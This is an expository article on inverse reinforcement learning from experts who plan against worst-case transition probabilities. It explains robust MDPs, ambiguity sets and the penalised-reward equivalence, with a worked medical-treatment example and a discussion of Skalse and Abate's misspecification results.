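# Inverse reinforcement learning from experts who plan for worst-case transitions

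## Learning rewards from behaviour, and what a robust expert does

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring what a decision-maker wants from a record of what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation and action, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In the inverse problem, an analyst watches a driver, a surgeon or a trader and looks for the reward function that would explain their choices. The literature calls any such demonstrator an "expert", skilled or not.

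Inferring what an expert wants from their behaviour requires an assumption about how they choose actions based on what they want. Most methods assume that the expert knows the chances of every outcome and picks the action that is best on average. But people often have only a rough idea of those chances, and a cautious person may prefer the action whose worst plausible result is least bad. Two doctors who value a patient's recovery equally can therefore prescribe different drugs if one is more cautious.

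### Markov decision processes

The standard model of the expert's situation is the Markov decision process. At each step the expert is in some state $s$, takes an action $a$, receives a reward $r(s,a)$ and moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $P(s'|s,a)$. "Markov" means that these transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, for example, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts as 8.1. The discounted sum of all rewards is called the return. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and a deterministic policy puts all the probability in each state on one action.

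The value function $V(s)$ is the return that the expert expects from state $s$ onwards. For an expert who acts as well as possible it satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$V(s)=\max_a\Big\{r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,V(s')\Big\}$$

The term in braces, usually written $Q(s,a)$, is the value of action $a$. It is the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state. The best policy takes the action with the highest $Q$. Since $V$ appears on both sides, the equation is usually solved by value iteration, which starts from any guess for $V$, computes the right-hand side, uses the result as the next guess and repeats. Each round multiplies the remaining error by at most $\gamma$, so the guesses converge to the equation's only solution.

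### Why many rewards fit one policy

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the policy and the transition probabilities and looks for the reward $r$. The answer is never unique. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour. Doubling every reward doubles every value but does not change the ranking of actions.

There is a less obvious source of ties. Take any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state, and replace the reward by

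$$r'(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

The change subtracts $\Phi(s)$ from the reward when the expert leaves state $s$ and adds the discounted $\Phi(s')$ when it arrives at the next state $s'$. The next step subtracts that same discounted amount, so along any path all the terms cancel except the first. Every action in state $s$ therefore loses exactly $\Phi(s)$ in value, and the expert behaves as before. Since $\Phi$ can take any value in each state, a process with a thousand states has a thousand free numbers of this kind.

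The feasible set contains every reward function that would produce the observed policy. Identifiability concerns whether unlimited data of a given kind would determine the reward, and up to which changes. The ties above are exact, so more observations of the same expert in the same environment do not break them. The deposit trick also uses $P$, so an analyst who is wrong about the expert's beliefs about transitions will get the ties wrong.

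### Soft policies and maximum likelihood

A model that assumes a perfectly optimal expert is hard to fit to data. It gives probability zero to any suboptimal action, so a single mistake in a thousand recorded choices rules out every reward function under which that choice was a mistake. The only reward functions left may be trivial ones, such as zero everywhere.

The common remedy is the soft policy, which takes better actions more often without always taking the best. It is the exact solution of a slightly altered problem, in which the expert's reward at each step includes a bonus $-\eta\ln\pi(a|s)$ for spreading probability over actions. The number $\eta$ is the temperature. The solution is

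$$\pi(a|s)=\frac{\exp(Q(s,a)/\eta)}{\sum_{b}\exp(Q(s,b)/\eta)},\qquad V(s)=\eta\ln\sum_b\exp(Q(s,b)/\eta)$$

where $Q$ has the same form as before and $V$ now includes the bonus. If two actions differ in value by 2, an expert with temperature 1 takes the better one 88% of the time. At temperature 10 the figure is 55%, close to a coin toss, and as the temperature approaches zero the expert becomes an ordinary optimiser.

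Every action now has a positive probability, and this is what turns reward learning into maximum likelihood, the standard statistical method of choosing the parameters under which the data were most probable. For a record of states and actions $(s_i,a_i)$, the logarithm of the likelihood of a candidate reward $r$ is

$$\sum_i \ln\pi_r(a_i|s_i)=\frac{1}{\eta}\sum_i\big(Q_r(s_i,a_i)-V_r(s_i)\big)$$

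The analyst guesses a reward, solves for $Q$ and $V$, computes this sum, adjusts the reward to increase the sum, and repeats. The likelihood of the record also includes the probabilities of the real transitions between states, but these do not depend on $r$, so they do not affect the comparison between rewards. In their December 2021 preprint, *Robust Entropy-regularized Markov Decision Processes*, Mai and Jaillet credit the approach to Brian Ziebart and colleagues, who proposed it for inverse reinforcement learning in 2008, and note that many later algorithms build on it.

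A soft policy carries more information than a deterministic one. The log of the ratio between two action probabilities, times the temperature $\eta$, equals the difference between the two action values, so the analyst learns both which action is better and by how much. The analyst can now detect a doubling of the reward at a fixed temperature, because it makes the expert more consistent. In practice the temperature is rarely known, and the analyst can recover only the ratio of reward to temperature. The deposit trick still can't be detected, because it shifts all the action values in a state equally.

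### Experts who do not know the odds

Everything so far relies on one set of transition probabilities that the expert takes as true. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, a technical report whose journal version appeared in 2005, follows decision analysts in keeping two words apart. Uncertainty is randomness with known probabilities, as with a fair die. Ambiguity means that the probabilities themselves are unknown. A robust Markov decision process is a model of the second situation. In place of a single $P$ it has an ambiguity set $\mathcal P$, which contains all the transition probabilities that the decision-maker treats as possible, and the objective is

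$$\max_\pi\min_{P\in\mathcal P}\;\mathbb E_{\pi,P}\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big)$$

The idea of planning for worst-case transitions goes back to the 1970s, according to Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann's *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026). Its modern form comes from Iyengar's work and from Nilim and El Ghaoui's *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2005). Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem's *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2013) later extended it to a wider class of ambiguity sets. All of them address the same practical problem. Planners estimate transition probabilities from limited data, and the best policy is often very sensitive to those estimates, so a plan that looks excellent under the estimates can do badly in use.

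The theory began as advice to planners, and Ho and colleagues list applications including medical decisions, hospital operations and energy systems. Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same mathematics as a hypothesis about how somebody already behaves. A robust expert is a demonstrator whose policy maximises the lowest expected return over the ambiguity set. A nominal expert maximises expected return under the nominal model, the single best estimate of the transition probabilities. *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity* (2021) calls the nominal expert's rule "as-if" because such a person plans as if the estimate were true. When Mai and Jaillet wrote, they knew of no inverse reinforcement learning method that dropped the assumption that the expert is certain of the dynamics.

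### A choice between two treatments

Suppose a doctor is choosing between two treatments. The standard one always leads to an outcome worth 6. The new one leads to an outcome worth 10 if it works and 0 if it fails. The doctor's best estimate is that it works with probability 0.8, but the trials were small, so the doctor considers any probability from 0.5 to 0.95 possible.

| | Standard treatment | New treatment |
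|---|---|---|
| Value under the nominal model | 6 | 8 |
| Lowest value over the ambiguity set | 6 | 5 |
| Uncertainty penalty | 0 | 3 |

A nominal expert compares 8 with 6 and prescribes the new treatment, while a robust expert compares 5 with 6 and does not. The last row gives the uncertainty penalty of an action, which is the expected next-state value under the nominal model minus the lowest expected next-state value over the ambiguity set. A robust expert assigns an action the value that a nominal expert with the same value function would, minus the discounted penalty.

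The robust doctor's choice depends only on the lower limit of the success rate, not the upper limit of 0.95. The doctor switches to the new treatment once the lower limit rises above 0.6. The robust doctor does not dislike gambles as such. If a large trial showed that the success rate was 0.8, this doctor would choose the new treatment, whereas a sufficiently risk-averse doctor would still refuse it. Ho and colleagues describe the decision-maker in a robust process as "risk neutral but ambiguity averse".

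### Where ambiguity sets come from

The doctor's range from 0.5 to 0.95 is an interval set, the simplest type, in which each probability lies between two limits and the probabilities sum to one. Intervals are easy to explain, but Nilim and El Ghaoui argue in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, the short conference version of their work, that intervals can represent statistical error poorly and lead to very conservative policies. With many possible next states, an interval set contains models in which many estimates are wrong at once, all by close to the maximum and all in the harmful direction, which is rare in real sampling error.

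Their alternative, which Iyengar also uses, is a ball defined by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Around a nominal distribution $\hat p$ the ball contains every $p$ with

$$D(p\,\|\,\hat p)=\sum_{s'}p(s')\ln\frac{p(s')}{\hat p(s')}\le\varepsilon$$

The radius $\varepsilon$ can come from data. Iyengar uses the standard large-sample result that, with $n$ observations of a state and action, $2n$ times the divergence between the true distribution and the estimated one approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, with one degree of freedom fewer than there are states. For the new treatment, which has two outcomes, a 95% confidence set has radius $3.84/(2n)$. If 16 of 20 trial patients recovered, the radius is 0.096, and the ball contains success rates from about 0.61 to 0.95. A doctor who used this radius would prescribe the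 new treatment even when planning for the worst case, so the doctor in the example is more cautious than 20 patients would justify by this method.

Contamination sets are even simpler. The expert gives weight $1-R$ to the nominal model and allows any distribution for the remaining $R$. The lowest expected next-state value is then $(1-R)$ times the expected value under the nominal model plus $R$ times the value of the worst state.

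These constructions can agree completely in a given choice. Each of the following sets, built around a success rate of 0.8, has 0.5 as its lowest member:

| Type of set | Size | Success rates in the set | Worst-case value of the new treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | limits 0.5 and 0.95 | 0.5 to 0.95 | 5 |
| Kullback-Leibler ball | $\varepsilon=0.223$ | 0.5 to 1 | 5 |
| Contamination | $R=0.375$ | 0.5 to 0.875 | 5 |

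Kullback-Leibler balls and contamination sets differ in other settings. A contamination set can include any outcome, but a Kullback-Leibler ball excludes outcomes to which the nominal model gives zero probability, because the divergence would be infinite. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis, 2026) also avoids this restriction, by measuring distance by how far the next state itself moves. This is a natural choice for a robot whose simulator is slightly inaccurate.

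### Rectangularity and the robust Bellman equation

An ambiguity set is a set of transition models, each of which gives a next-state distribution for every state-action pair. The difficulty of the expert's problem depends on whether these distributions can vary independently of one another.

Under (s,a)-rectangularity, each pair of state and action has its own set $\mathcal P_{sa}$, and any combination of choices from those sets is in $\mathcal P$. Under s-rectangularity, choices are independent between states, but those for different actions in the same state may constrain each other. *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a tutorial survey by Suilen, Badings and colleagues, gives an example in which the chance of reaching a certain state under action $b$ must be twice the chance under action $a$. Two drugs that rely on the same biological mechanism would be linked in a similar way, because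 if the mechanism fails in a patient, both drugs fail. If the chances also had to match those in another state, the set would not be rectangular at all, and planning would become much harder. Ho and colleagues report that for general sets, even finding the worst case of one fixed policy is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case, and the best policy may depend on the entire history.

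Iyengar's derivation under (s,a)-rectangularity treats the worst case as the move of an imaginary opponent, usually called nature, who picks transition probabilities after seeing the policy. Today's pick does not limit tomorrow's. The minimum over all future picks can therefore move inside the average over next states, where it is simply the worst-case value from the next state onwards. What remains is a one-step problem, the robust Bellman equation:

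$$V(s)=\max_a\Big\{r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{p\in\mathcal P_{sa}}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,V(s')\Big\}$$

Here $V$ is the worst-case return from each state onwards. The distributions that attain the minimum, taken together, make up the worst-case model. Iyengar proved that value iteration still works, with errors shrinking by the same factor $\gamma$ in each round, and that a deterministic policy is good enough. The extra labour is the inner minimum. For a Kullback-Leibler ball it reduces to a search over a single number $\beta$:

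$$\min_{p}\sum_{s'}p(s')V(s')=\max_{\beta>0}\Big\{-\beta\ln\sum_{s'}\hat p(s')\,e^{-V(s')/\beta}-\beta\varepsilon\Big\}$$

When the best $\beta$ is positive, the minimising distribution is the nominal one with each probability multiplied by $e^{-V(s')/\beta}$ and then rescaled, which shifts probability from high-value states to low-value ones.

The model allows the transition probabilities to change each time the expert returns to the same state. This seems implausible as psychology, since a drug's true success rate presumably stays the same. The assumption makes no difference for an expert who follows a fixed policy, because Iyengar proved that such a policy has the same worst-case value whether or not the probabilities can change between visits. But it matters for an expert who learns on the job, because the best plan against a fixed but unknown success rate uses past results. A doctor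 who revises the odds after every patient is not a robust expert in the sense of this equation.

The expert's behaviour also changes when the uncertainty is linked across actions. In another of Suilen and colleagues' examples, action $a$ gives a reward of 50 with probability $x$ and 100 otherwise, action $b$ has the two rewards swapped, and $x$ is between 0.1 and 0.9. If nature chooses $x$ after the expert acts, the expert can guarantee an expected reward of only 55. If nature must choose $x$ beforehand, the expert can guarantee 75, but only by tossing a fair coin between the actions, because choosing either one with certainty has a worst case of 55. Ho and colleagues make the general point that under s-rectangularity all the optimal policies may be randomised. Variation that looks like noise in the expert's recorded behaviour may therefore be deliberate hedging.

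### The soft robust policy

Fitting a robust expert by maximum likelihood requires a soft version of the robust policy, and Mai and Jaillet derived one. Their Theorem 3.1 covers (s,a)-rectangular sets. The expert maximises the worst-case return with the bonus $-\eta\ln\pi(a|s)$ included, and the solution is

$$\pi(a|s)=\frac{\exp\Big(\big(r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{p\in\mathcal P_{sa}}\sum_{s'}p(s')V(s')\big)/\eta\Big)}{\sum_b\exp\Big(\big(r(s,b)+\gamma\min_{p\in\mathcal P_{sb}}\sum_{s'}p(s')V(s')\big)/\eta\Big)}$$

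with $V(s)$ equal to $\eta$ times the logarithm of the denominator. The form is that of the ordinary soft policy. The one change is that the worst-case next value has replaced the average next value.

The result depends on taking the minimum separately for each action. For a given policy, nature wants to minimise

$$\sum_a\pi(a|s)\Big(r(s,a)-\eta\ln\pi(a|s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p_a(s')V(s')\Big)$$

Each distribution $p_a$ appears in only one term, and that term's weight is never negative. When the sets for different actions are independent, nature does best by minimising each term separately, and the minimising distributions don't depend on the policy. The expert can therefore compute one worst-case value per action before choosing. Under s-rectangularity this argument fails, because a harmful $p_a$ may force a milder $p_b$, and nature's best compromise depends on how often the expert takes each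 action. Mai and Jaillet handle that case in a separate theorem, which requires the sets to be convex and compact. The policy is again soft, but it is computed against a single compromise distribution that nature chooses for all the actions together.

In the treatment example, suppose each outcome is the value of the next state, with no immediate reward and no discounting. At temperature 1, a soft nominal expert prescribes the new treatment to 88% of patients, while a soft robust expert with the same values prescribes it to 27%. An analyst who has the ambiguity set can replace the ordinary formula in the likelihood with the robust one. Mai and Jaillet propose a learning algorithm based on this substitution.

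### Other uses of the word "robust"

Work called "robust inverse reinforcement learning" often addresses a different problem. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) protects the learner against differences between its dynamics and the expert's. Mai and Jaillet contrast this with their own setting, where the expert is uncertain about the dynamics and the learner is told what that uncertainty is. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) is closer to their setting, because it estimates the expert's reward together with the expert's own model of the dynamics. That expert still has a single model, which may be mistaken, and no ambiguity set. The robustness is in the learner's final policy, and it appears when the learner assumes in advance that the expert's model is highly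 accurate.

"Robust" also describes learners that guard against bad data, such as demonstrations with recording errors, careless choices or deliberate tampering. The usual aim is to keep a few bad records from moving the estimated reward far from the estimate the other records would give.

A hospital could face all of these problems at once. Its doctors may avoid the new treatment because they fear a low success rate. The analyst studying them may lack reliable outcome figures for either treatment, and some of the recorded prescriptions may be typing errors. Better figures and careful data cleaning would help with the last two problems, but the analyst still would not know that the doctors had planned for a success rate of 0.5 when their best estimate was 0.8.

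## The error made by reading a robust expert as an optimal one

An analyst who does not know how cautiously the hospital's doctors plan can still run a standard learning algorithm on their prescriptions. The algorithm will find a reward function that fits the records with no sign of a problem, but the function will be wrong. The robust Bellman equation shows exactly how it will differ from the doctors' true reward function.

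### The penalised reward

Write $\hat P$ for the nominal model, $u(s,a)$ for the uncertainty penalty and $V$, as before, for the worst-case return. Under (s,a)-rectangularity, the minimum in the robust Bellman equation equals the nominal average of $V$ minus $u(s,a)$, so a robust expert values action $a$ in state $s$ at

$$Q(s,a)=\big[r(s,a)-\gamma u(s,a)\big]+\gamma\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'|s,a)V(s')$$

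The rearranged right-hand side is an ordinary action value with transition probabilities $\hat P$ and reward $\tilde r=r-\gamma u$. Since $V$ is the largest of these action values in each state, it satisfies the ordinary Bellman equation for $\tilde r$. That equation has only one solution, so $V$ is also the value function of a nominal expert whose reward is $\tilde r$. The two experts assign the same value to every action and therefore behave identically. The same rearrangement works for Mai and Jaillet's soft robust policy, where the action probabilities also match.

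A standard learner assumes a nominal expert, so it recovers $\tilde r$, up to the usual ties, instead of the true reward $r$. In effect, it treats the expert as disliking actions with uncertain results in themselves. The ties from the previous section do not explain this error, because they lower every action in a state by the same amount, while the penalty lowers uncertain actions relative to certain ones.

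The equivalence is a known result in planning. Kumar, Levy and colleagues (2022) proved it in *Efficient Policy Iteration for Robust Markov Decision Processes via Regularization* for ambiguity sets that are balls around the nominal model, and *An Efficient Solution to s-Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) restates the theorem. They wanted to make robust planning faster, and a planner who subtracts the right penalty from the reward can compute a robust policy almost as quickly as an ordinary one. The same equation applies in inverse reinforcement learning, but there the expert has already subtracted the penalty without the analyst knowing.

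Kumar and colleagues also give the penalty in closed form. If the ball has radius $\beta$, the penalty is $\beta$ times a measure of how much the values of the possible next states differ. The measure depends on how the ball measures distance. Contamination sets have a similar formula, which follows from their definition. For the new treatment, with outcomes worth 10 and 0, a nominal success rate of 0.8 and a lowest rate of 0.5, all of them give the same penalty:

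| Ambiguity set | Uncertainty penalty | New treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Ball in the sum of absolute changes ($L_1$) | $\beta$ × half the range of next-state values | 0.6 × 5 = 3 |
| Ball in Euclidean distance ($L_2$) | $\beta$ × Euclidean distance of the values from their mean | 0.424 × 7.07 = 3 |
| Contamination set | $R$ × (nominal average − lowest value) | 0.375 × 8 = 3 |

The theorem requires balls small enough to contain only valid probability distributions. The two balls in the table break this condition because they allow a success rate of 1.1, but removing the part above 1 does not change the lowest value.

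An earlier paper, *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (2021), did not require the changes in probability to sum to zero, so its penalty grows with the size of the values rather than their spread. Under that penalty, adding 100 to the value of every state would make an expert look far more cautious, even though the expert's choice would be the same. Kumar and colleagues corrected this.

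So the penalty depends on the expert's ignorance and on what is at stake. If the same doctor were equally unsure about an ointment whose outcomes were worth 1 and 0, the penalty would be 0.3. If every outcome were equally good, it would be zero. The penalty also affects earlier decisions. Suppose a family doctor can refer patients to a clinic that offers only the new treatment. The referral certainly leads to the clinic, so it carries no penalty of its own, but a robust family doctor values the clinic at 5 instead of 8 and is less inclined to refer. An analyst who sees only the referrals has to attribute this reluctance to some dislike of the clinic.

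Under s-rectangularity, the uncertainty about different actions can be linked, and Kumar and colleagues show that the penalty then depends on how the expert mixes the actions. For a soft expert, the rearrangement still works if $u$ compares the nominal model with the compromise distribution in Mai and Jaillet's second theorem. But $u$ can now be negative for some actions, because nature may have to improve the odds of one treatment to worsen the odds of another. For an expert without the soft bonus, the penalised reward leaves some behaviour unexplained. In the earlier example of an expert who guarantees 75 by tossing a fair coin, both actions are worth 75 under nature's best choice. A nominal expert who saw those values would be indifferent between all mixtures, so the analyst cannot explain why the coin is fair.

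### What the prescriptions seem to reveal

Suppose the analyst knows that a successful new treatment is worth 10 to the doctor and a failed one 0, and wants to learn the value $x$ of the standard outcome, which is actually 6. The doctor's best estimate of the new treatment's success rate is 0.8, but the doctor plans for 0.5 and so always prescribes the standard treatment.

An analyst who assumes a nominal expert reasons that the doctor turned down an option worth 8, so $x$ must be at least 8. An analyst who knows the ambiguity set uses the option's worst case, which is 5, and concludes that $x$ must be at least 5. The second bound is weaker but correct, while the first excludes the true value of $x$.

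Soft behaviour makes the error easier to measure. At temperature 1, the soft robust doctor prescribes the new treatment to 27% of patients. The log-odds are about −1, so the analyst can infer that the doctor values the new treatment about 1 lower than the standard one, whose value is $x$. An analyst who assumes the doctor is optimal uses the new treatment's nominal value of 8 and gets $x=9$. Using its worst-case value of 5 gives the correct answer, $x=6$. The error is therefore 3, which is the size of the uncertainty penalty.

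More data only makes the analyst more confident in the wrong value of $x$. If 27% of 100 patients receive the new treatment, the usual 95% confidence interval for $x$ under the nominal assumption runs from about 8.6 to 9.4. With the same percentage of 10,000 patients, it runs from 8.96 to 9.04. Mai and Jaillet gave this kind of error as a reason for their work, warning that learners who ignore an expert's uncertainty about the dynamics would infer inaccurate rewards.

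### A belief stored as a value

The error matters when somebody uses the inferred reward to make decisions. Suppose a hospital builds a machine that recommends treatments according to the doctor's values, and a large trial has since shown that the new treatment works with probability 0.7, which gives it an expected value of 7. With the odds known, the doctor would choose the new treatment, because the standard one is worth only 6 to the doctor. But a machine that has learned $x=8$, the lowest value of the standard treatment that fits the nominal assumption, would recommend the standard treatment.

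This machine recommends the wrong treatment for every known success rate between 0.6 and 0.8. A machine with the soft estimate of 9 does so between 0.6 and 0.9. Near the top of that wider range, each wrong recommendation lowers the expected value by almost 3 on the doctor's scale, nearly half the value of the standard outcome.

The doctor was reluctant because of a belief about the new treatment, but the learner has recorded that reluctance as part of what the doctor wants. Trial results should change the belief, but they give a planner no reason to revise the learned reward function, so the planner stays cautious even after the treatment is well understood.

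The caution can also become outdated when the doctor's beliefs stay the same. Suppose a rescue drug becomes available that makes failure worth 4 instead of 0. The worst case of the new treatment rises from 5 to 7, and the doctor switches to it. The machine with $x=9$ now calculates a value of 8.8 for the new treatment and still recommends the standard one. The doctor's penalty has fallen from 3 to 1.8 because success and failure now differ less in value, but the machine still uses the $x$ it learned before the drug was available.

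The error can also lead the machine to take risks that the doctor would reject. Suppose supplies of the standard drug become unreliable, so that it reaches only 60% of patients in time, and the others have an outcome worth 0. A third treatment guarantees an outcome worth 5. By the doctor's values, the standard drug is now worth 3.6, so the third treatment is clearly better. The machine multiplies its inflated value of 9 by 0.6, gets 5.4, and chooses the standard drug. This happens because the analyst learned an exaggerated value for one particular outcome rather than a general preference for safety.

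In this last case, the result depends on how the analyst set up the learning problem. If the reward function had a separate term for prescribing the new treatment, the learner could have put the same error into that term as a penalty of 3 and left the standard outcome at 6. Both versions fit the doctor's records equally well but lead to different recommendations once the supply fails.

This is a particular problem when a machine learns a person's preferences in order to act on them. People usually build such machines to use better information than the person had, or to work in places where the person never did. The person's old beliefs are most likely to be out of date in those conditions.

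### Caution counted twice

Engineers may also want the machine to plan for the worst case, since its own estimates are uncertain too. If the reward is already penalised, this applies the same precaution twice.

The doctor's values require a lowest plausible success rate of 0.6, but a machine that plans for the worst case with $x=8$ requires 0.8. The earlier trial of 20 patients, with its lower limit of about 0.61, would meet the doctor's threshold but not the machine's. If the observed recovery rate stays at 80%, no trial, however large, will meet the machine's threshold, because the lower limit of the confidence set approaches 0.8 without reaching it.

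With the soft estimate, the machine counts the penalty twice if it plans with the doctor's own range of 0.5 to 0.95. It compares a worst case of 5 with a standard outcome that it values at 9, whereas the doctor compared 5 with 6. The gap grows from 1 to 4 because the machine applies the penalty of 3 once through its planning and once through the reward. In longer problems the second penalty may differ from the first, because the machine calculates it from its own value function.

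A machine that uses the penalised reward should therefore plan with the nominal model, and a machine that plans for the worst case should use a reward with the expert's penalty removed. Either combination reproduces the doctor's behaviour in the original setting, but only the second can respond correctly when the range of plausible success rates changes.

### When copying the caution is enough

The penalised reward is adequate if a hospital only wants a machine that treats next week's patients as its best doctors would, using the same drugs and the same trial results. The equivalence guarantees that a machine that plans with $\tilde r$ and the nominal model will choose what the doctors choose. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) makes a similar distinction: inferred preferences must match the demonstrator's real intentions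 if the goal is to understand what somebody wants, but not if the goal is imitation and the preferences help with that.

Copying may even be the better choice. Perhaps the trial patients were younger than the hospital's own, and the doctors' lower limit of 0.5 reflects experience that nobody has written down. A machine that removed the doctors' caution and relied on the published 0.8 would then do worse than one that copied them.

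The reply is right where the machine shares the expert's setting and ignorance, but it is harder to defend for imitation in general. Skalse and Abate mention that learning a reward can make an imitator more reliable in situations outside the training data. A hospital that only wanted to repeat recorded choices in recorded situations could copy the policy directly. The reward is most useful in new situations, where the stored penalty may no longer be right.

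### How far a wrong behavioural model can distort the reward

The treatment example has one choice and convenient numbers. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) ask more generally how wrong a learner's assumptions can be before the inferred reward becomes unreliable. They define a behavioural model as any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The learner assumes the expert follows a model $f$, but the expert follows a different model $g$. If the expert's true reward is $R^*$, the learner infers some reward $R$ for which $f(R)=g(R^*)$. Here $f$ would be the soft nominal expert and $g$ the soft robust one.

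To say how far $R$ is from $R^*$ they need a distance between reward functions, and the ordinary Euclidean distance will not do. Multiplying a reward by a million moves it a long way without changing any decision, while a tiny reward and its negative are close together and rank all policies in opposite orders. Their STARC distance (short for "standardised reward comparison") avoids both problems:

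- Take all the reward functions that differ from the given one only by the deposit trick or by changes that leave the expected reward of every action the same, and keep the smallest of them.
- Divide it by its length, so that scale no longer matters.
- Do the same for the other reward function, and take half the Euclidean distance between the two results.

The distance runs from 0 to 1. It is 0 exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order, and 1 when they are exact opposites. Skalse and Abate call 0.5 "very large" and describe such rewards as nearly orthogonal. But 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, and a right angle gives a distance of 0.71.

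The distance also limits how much harm a wrong reward can do. Let $J_R(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ under reward $R$. If the learned reward $R$ ranks policy $\pi_2$ at least as high as $\pi_1$, then

$$J_{R^*}(\pi_1)-J_{R^*}(\pi_2)\le U\cdot\Big(\max_\pi J_{R^*}(\pi)-\min_\pi J_{R^*}(\pi)\Big)\cdot d(R^*,R)$$

for some constant $U$ that is the same for all rewards. The left-hand side is what the expert loses if somebody uses the learned reward to choose $\pi_2$ over $\pi_1$. A matching lower bound ensures that a large distance always means a large possible loss. Both bounds are relative to the gap between the best and the worst policy.

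A model $f$ is then $\varepsilon$-robust to $g$ if the learned reward is always within $\varepsilon$ of the true one. The full definition also requires that the learned reward be within $\varepsilon$ when the learner's model is correct, that $g$ never produce a policy that $f$ cannot, and that the two models differ.

Their first theorem covers every behavioural model $f$ that, when correct, identifies the ranking of policies, as the soft nominal model does. Such an $f$ is $\varepsilon$-robust to $g$ if and only if $g$ amounts to distorting the reward by at most $\varepsilon$ and then applying $f$. In symbols, $g(R)=f(t(R))$ for some function $t$ with $d(R,t(R))\le\varepsilon$ for every $R$.

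Skalse and Abate do not discuss robust experts, but the derivation at the start of this section gives the function $t$, which subtracts the discounted uncertainty penalty from the reward. A learner that assumes a nominal expert is therefore safe to within $\varepsilon$ exactly when subtracting the penalty never moves any reward further than $\varepsilon$.

In the treatment example, this error moves the reward as far as possible, a distance of 1. Under the nominal model, the doctor's true values are 8 for the new treatment and 6 for the standard one. The penalised values are 5 and 6, which reverses the ranking. Because the example has only one choice between two actions, reversing the ranking makes the two rewards exact opposites.

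The distance can be 1 even when the ambiguity set is tiny. Suppose the doctor considers success rates only as low as 0.79 and values the standard outcome at 7.95. The true values are 8 and 7.95, and the penalised values are 7.9 and 7.95, so the ranking reverses and the distance is 1. But a machine that acted on this mistake would lose only 0.05 per patient. The distance is large because 0.05 is also the whole gap between the best and worst policies. This weakens the theorem as a practical warning. The theorem shows that no guarantee holds for every possible reward, but the rewards that break the guarantee may be ones for which the expert barely cares which policy is used.

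The longer work by Skalse and Abate also examines which errors are completely harmless, an approach that began with *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). If the learner must recover the exact ranking of policies, a wrong temperature is the only harmless error under the soft nominal model, and no error is harmless when the learner assumes a perfectly optimal expert.

They find that the Boltzmann-rational model is more tolerant. This close relative of the soft policy applies the same exponential formula to the action values of a perfect optimiser. If the learner only needs the right optimal policies, the model tolerates any expert who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. Many kinds of human sloppiness meet this condition. The robust doctor doesn't, because caution leads the doctor to give 73% of patients the standard treatment when the nominal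 model favours the new one.

### Slightly wrong beliefs

Another of their theorems concerns a learner who is right about how the expert chooses but wrong about the transition probabilities the expert has in mind. Suppose a behavioural model is unaffected by changes that leave the expected reward of every action the same, which is true of all the standard models. If the assumed transition probabilities differ from the expert's, however slightly, the model is not $\varepsilon$-robust for any $\varepsilon$ below 0.5. This holds whichever transition probabilities and discount factor one uses to measure the distance. A wrong discount factor has the same effect, provided that the expert's actions affect what happens next.

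For example, suppose two nominal doctors both believe that a new treatment works with probability 0.79, and both value the standard outcome at 10. One values success at 10 and failure at 0. The other dreads failure, valuing success at 115 and failure at −395. The new treatment has an expected value of 7.9 for both doctors, so they behave identically.

An analyst mistakenly assumes the doctors believe the rate is 0.8. At that rate the treatment is worth 8 to one doctor and 13 to the other, so their true values now rank the two treatments in opposite orders, and the distance between them is 1. The analyst cannot tell the doctors apart, so must give the same answer for both. Any single answer is at least 0.5 away from one of them. The theorem's threshold comes from this bound.

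The proof works only if the values of success and failure can vary together. If the analyst already knows that they are 10 and 0, as in the original example, an error of 0.01 in the assumed belief shifts the estimate of the standard outcome by only 0.1. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that limiting the candidate rewards may avoid their negative results, but say this is not straightforward because the true reward has to remain among the candidates. A reward under which the doctor dreads failure is plausible, so excluding it could mean excluding the true one.

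The theorem compares two fixed transition models, so it does not directly describe a robust expert, whose worst-case model depends on the reward. For example, the treatment doctor plans for a success rate of 0.5 because success is better than failure. If failure were better, the worst case would be 0.95. For a robust expert, the relevant result is the first theorem, with the penalty as the distortion.

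A correct behavioural model also does not make it safe to use a learned reward in a new environment. Skalse and Abate prove that even when all the learner's assumptions are true, a reward learned under one set of transition probabilities can be at the maximum distance of 1 from the true reward under another. The two doctors again show why. An analyst who correctly assumes 0.79 still cannot tell them apart, and they disagree at 0.8. Knowing the ambiguity set therefore removes the error from the penalty, but the analyst still needs outside information about success and failure before applying the learned reward elsewhere.

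A similar theorem covers small changes in the observed policy, which could come from limited data as well as from a wrong model. For any continuous behavioural model, including the soft ones, two very different rewards can produce arbitrarily close policies. Skalse and Abate point out that their proof relies on rewards very close to zero, which they consider unlikely in practice. An expert with such a reward is nearly indifferent between all actions and chooses almost at random, whichever actions it slightly prefers.

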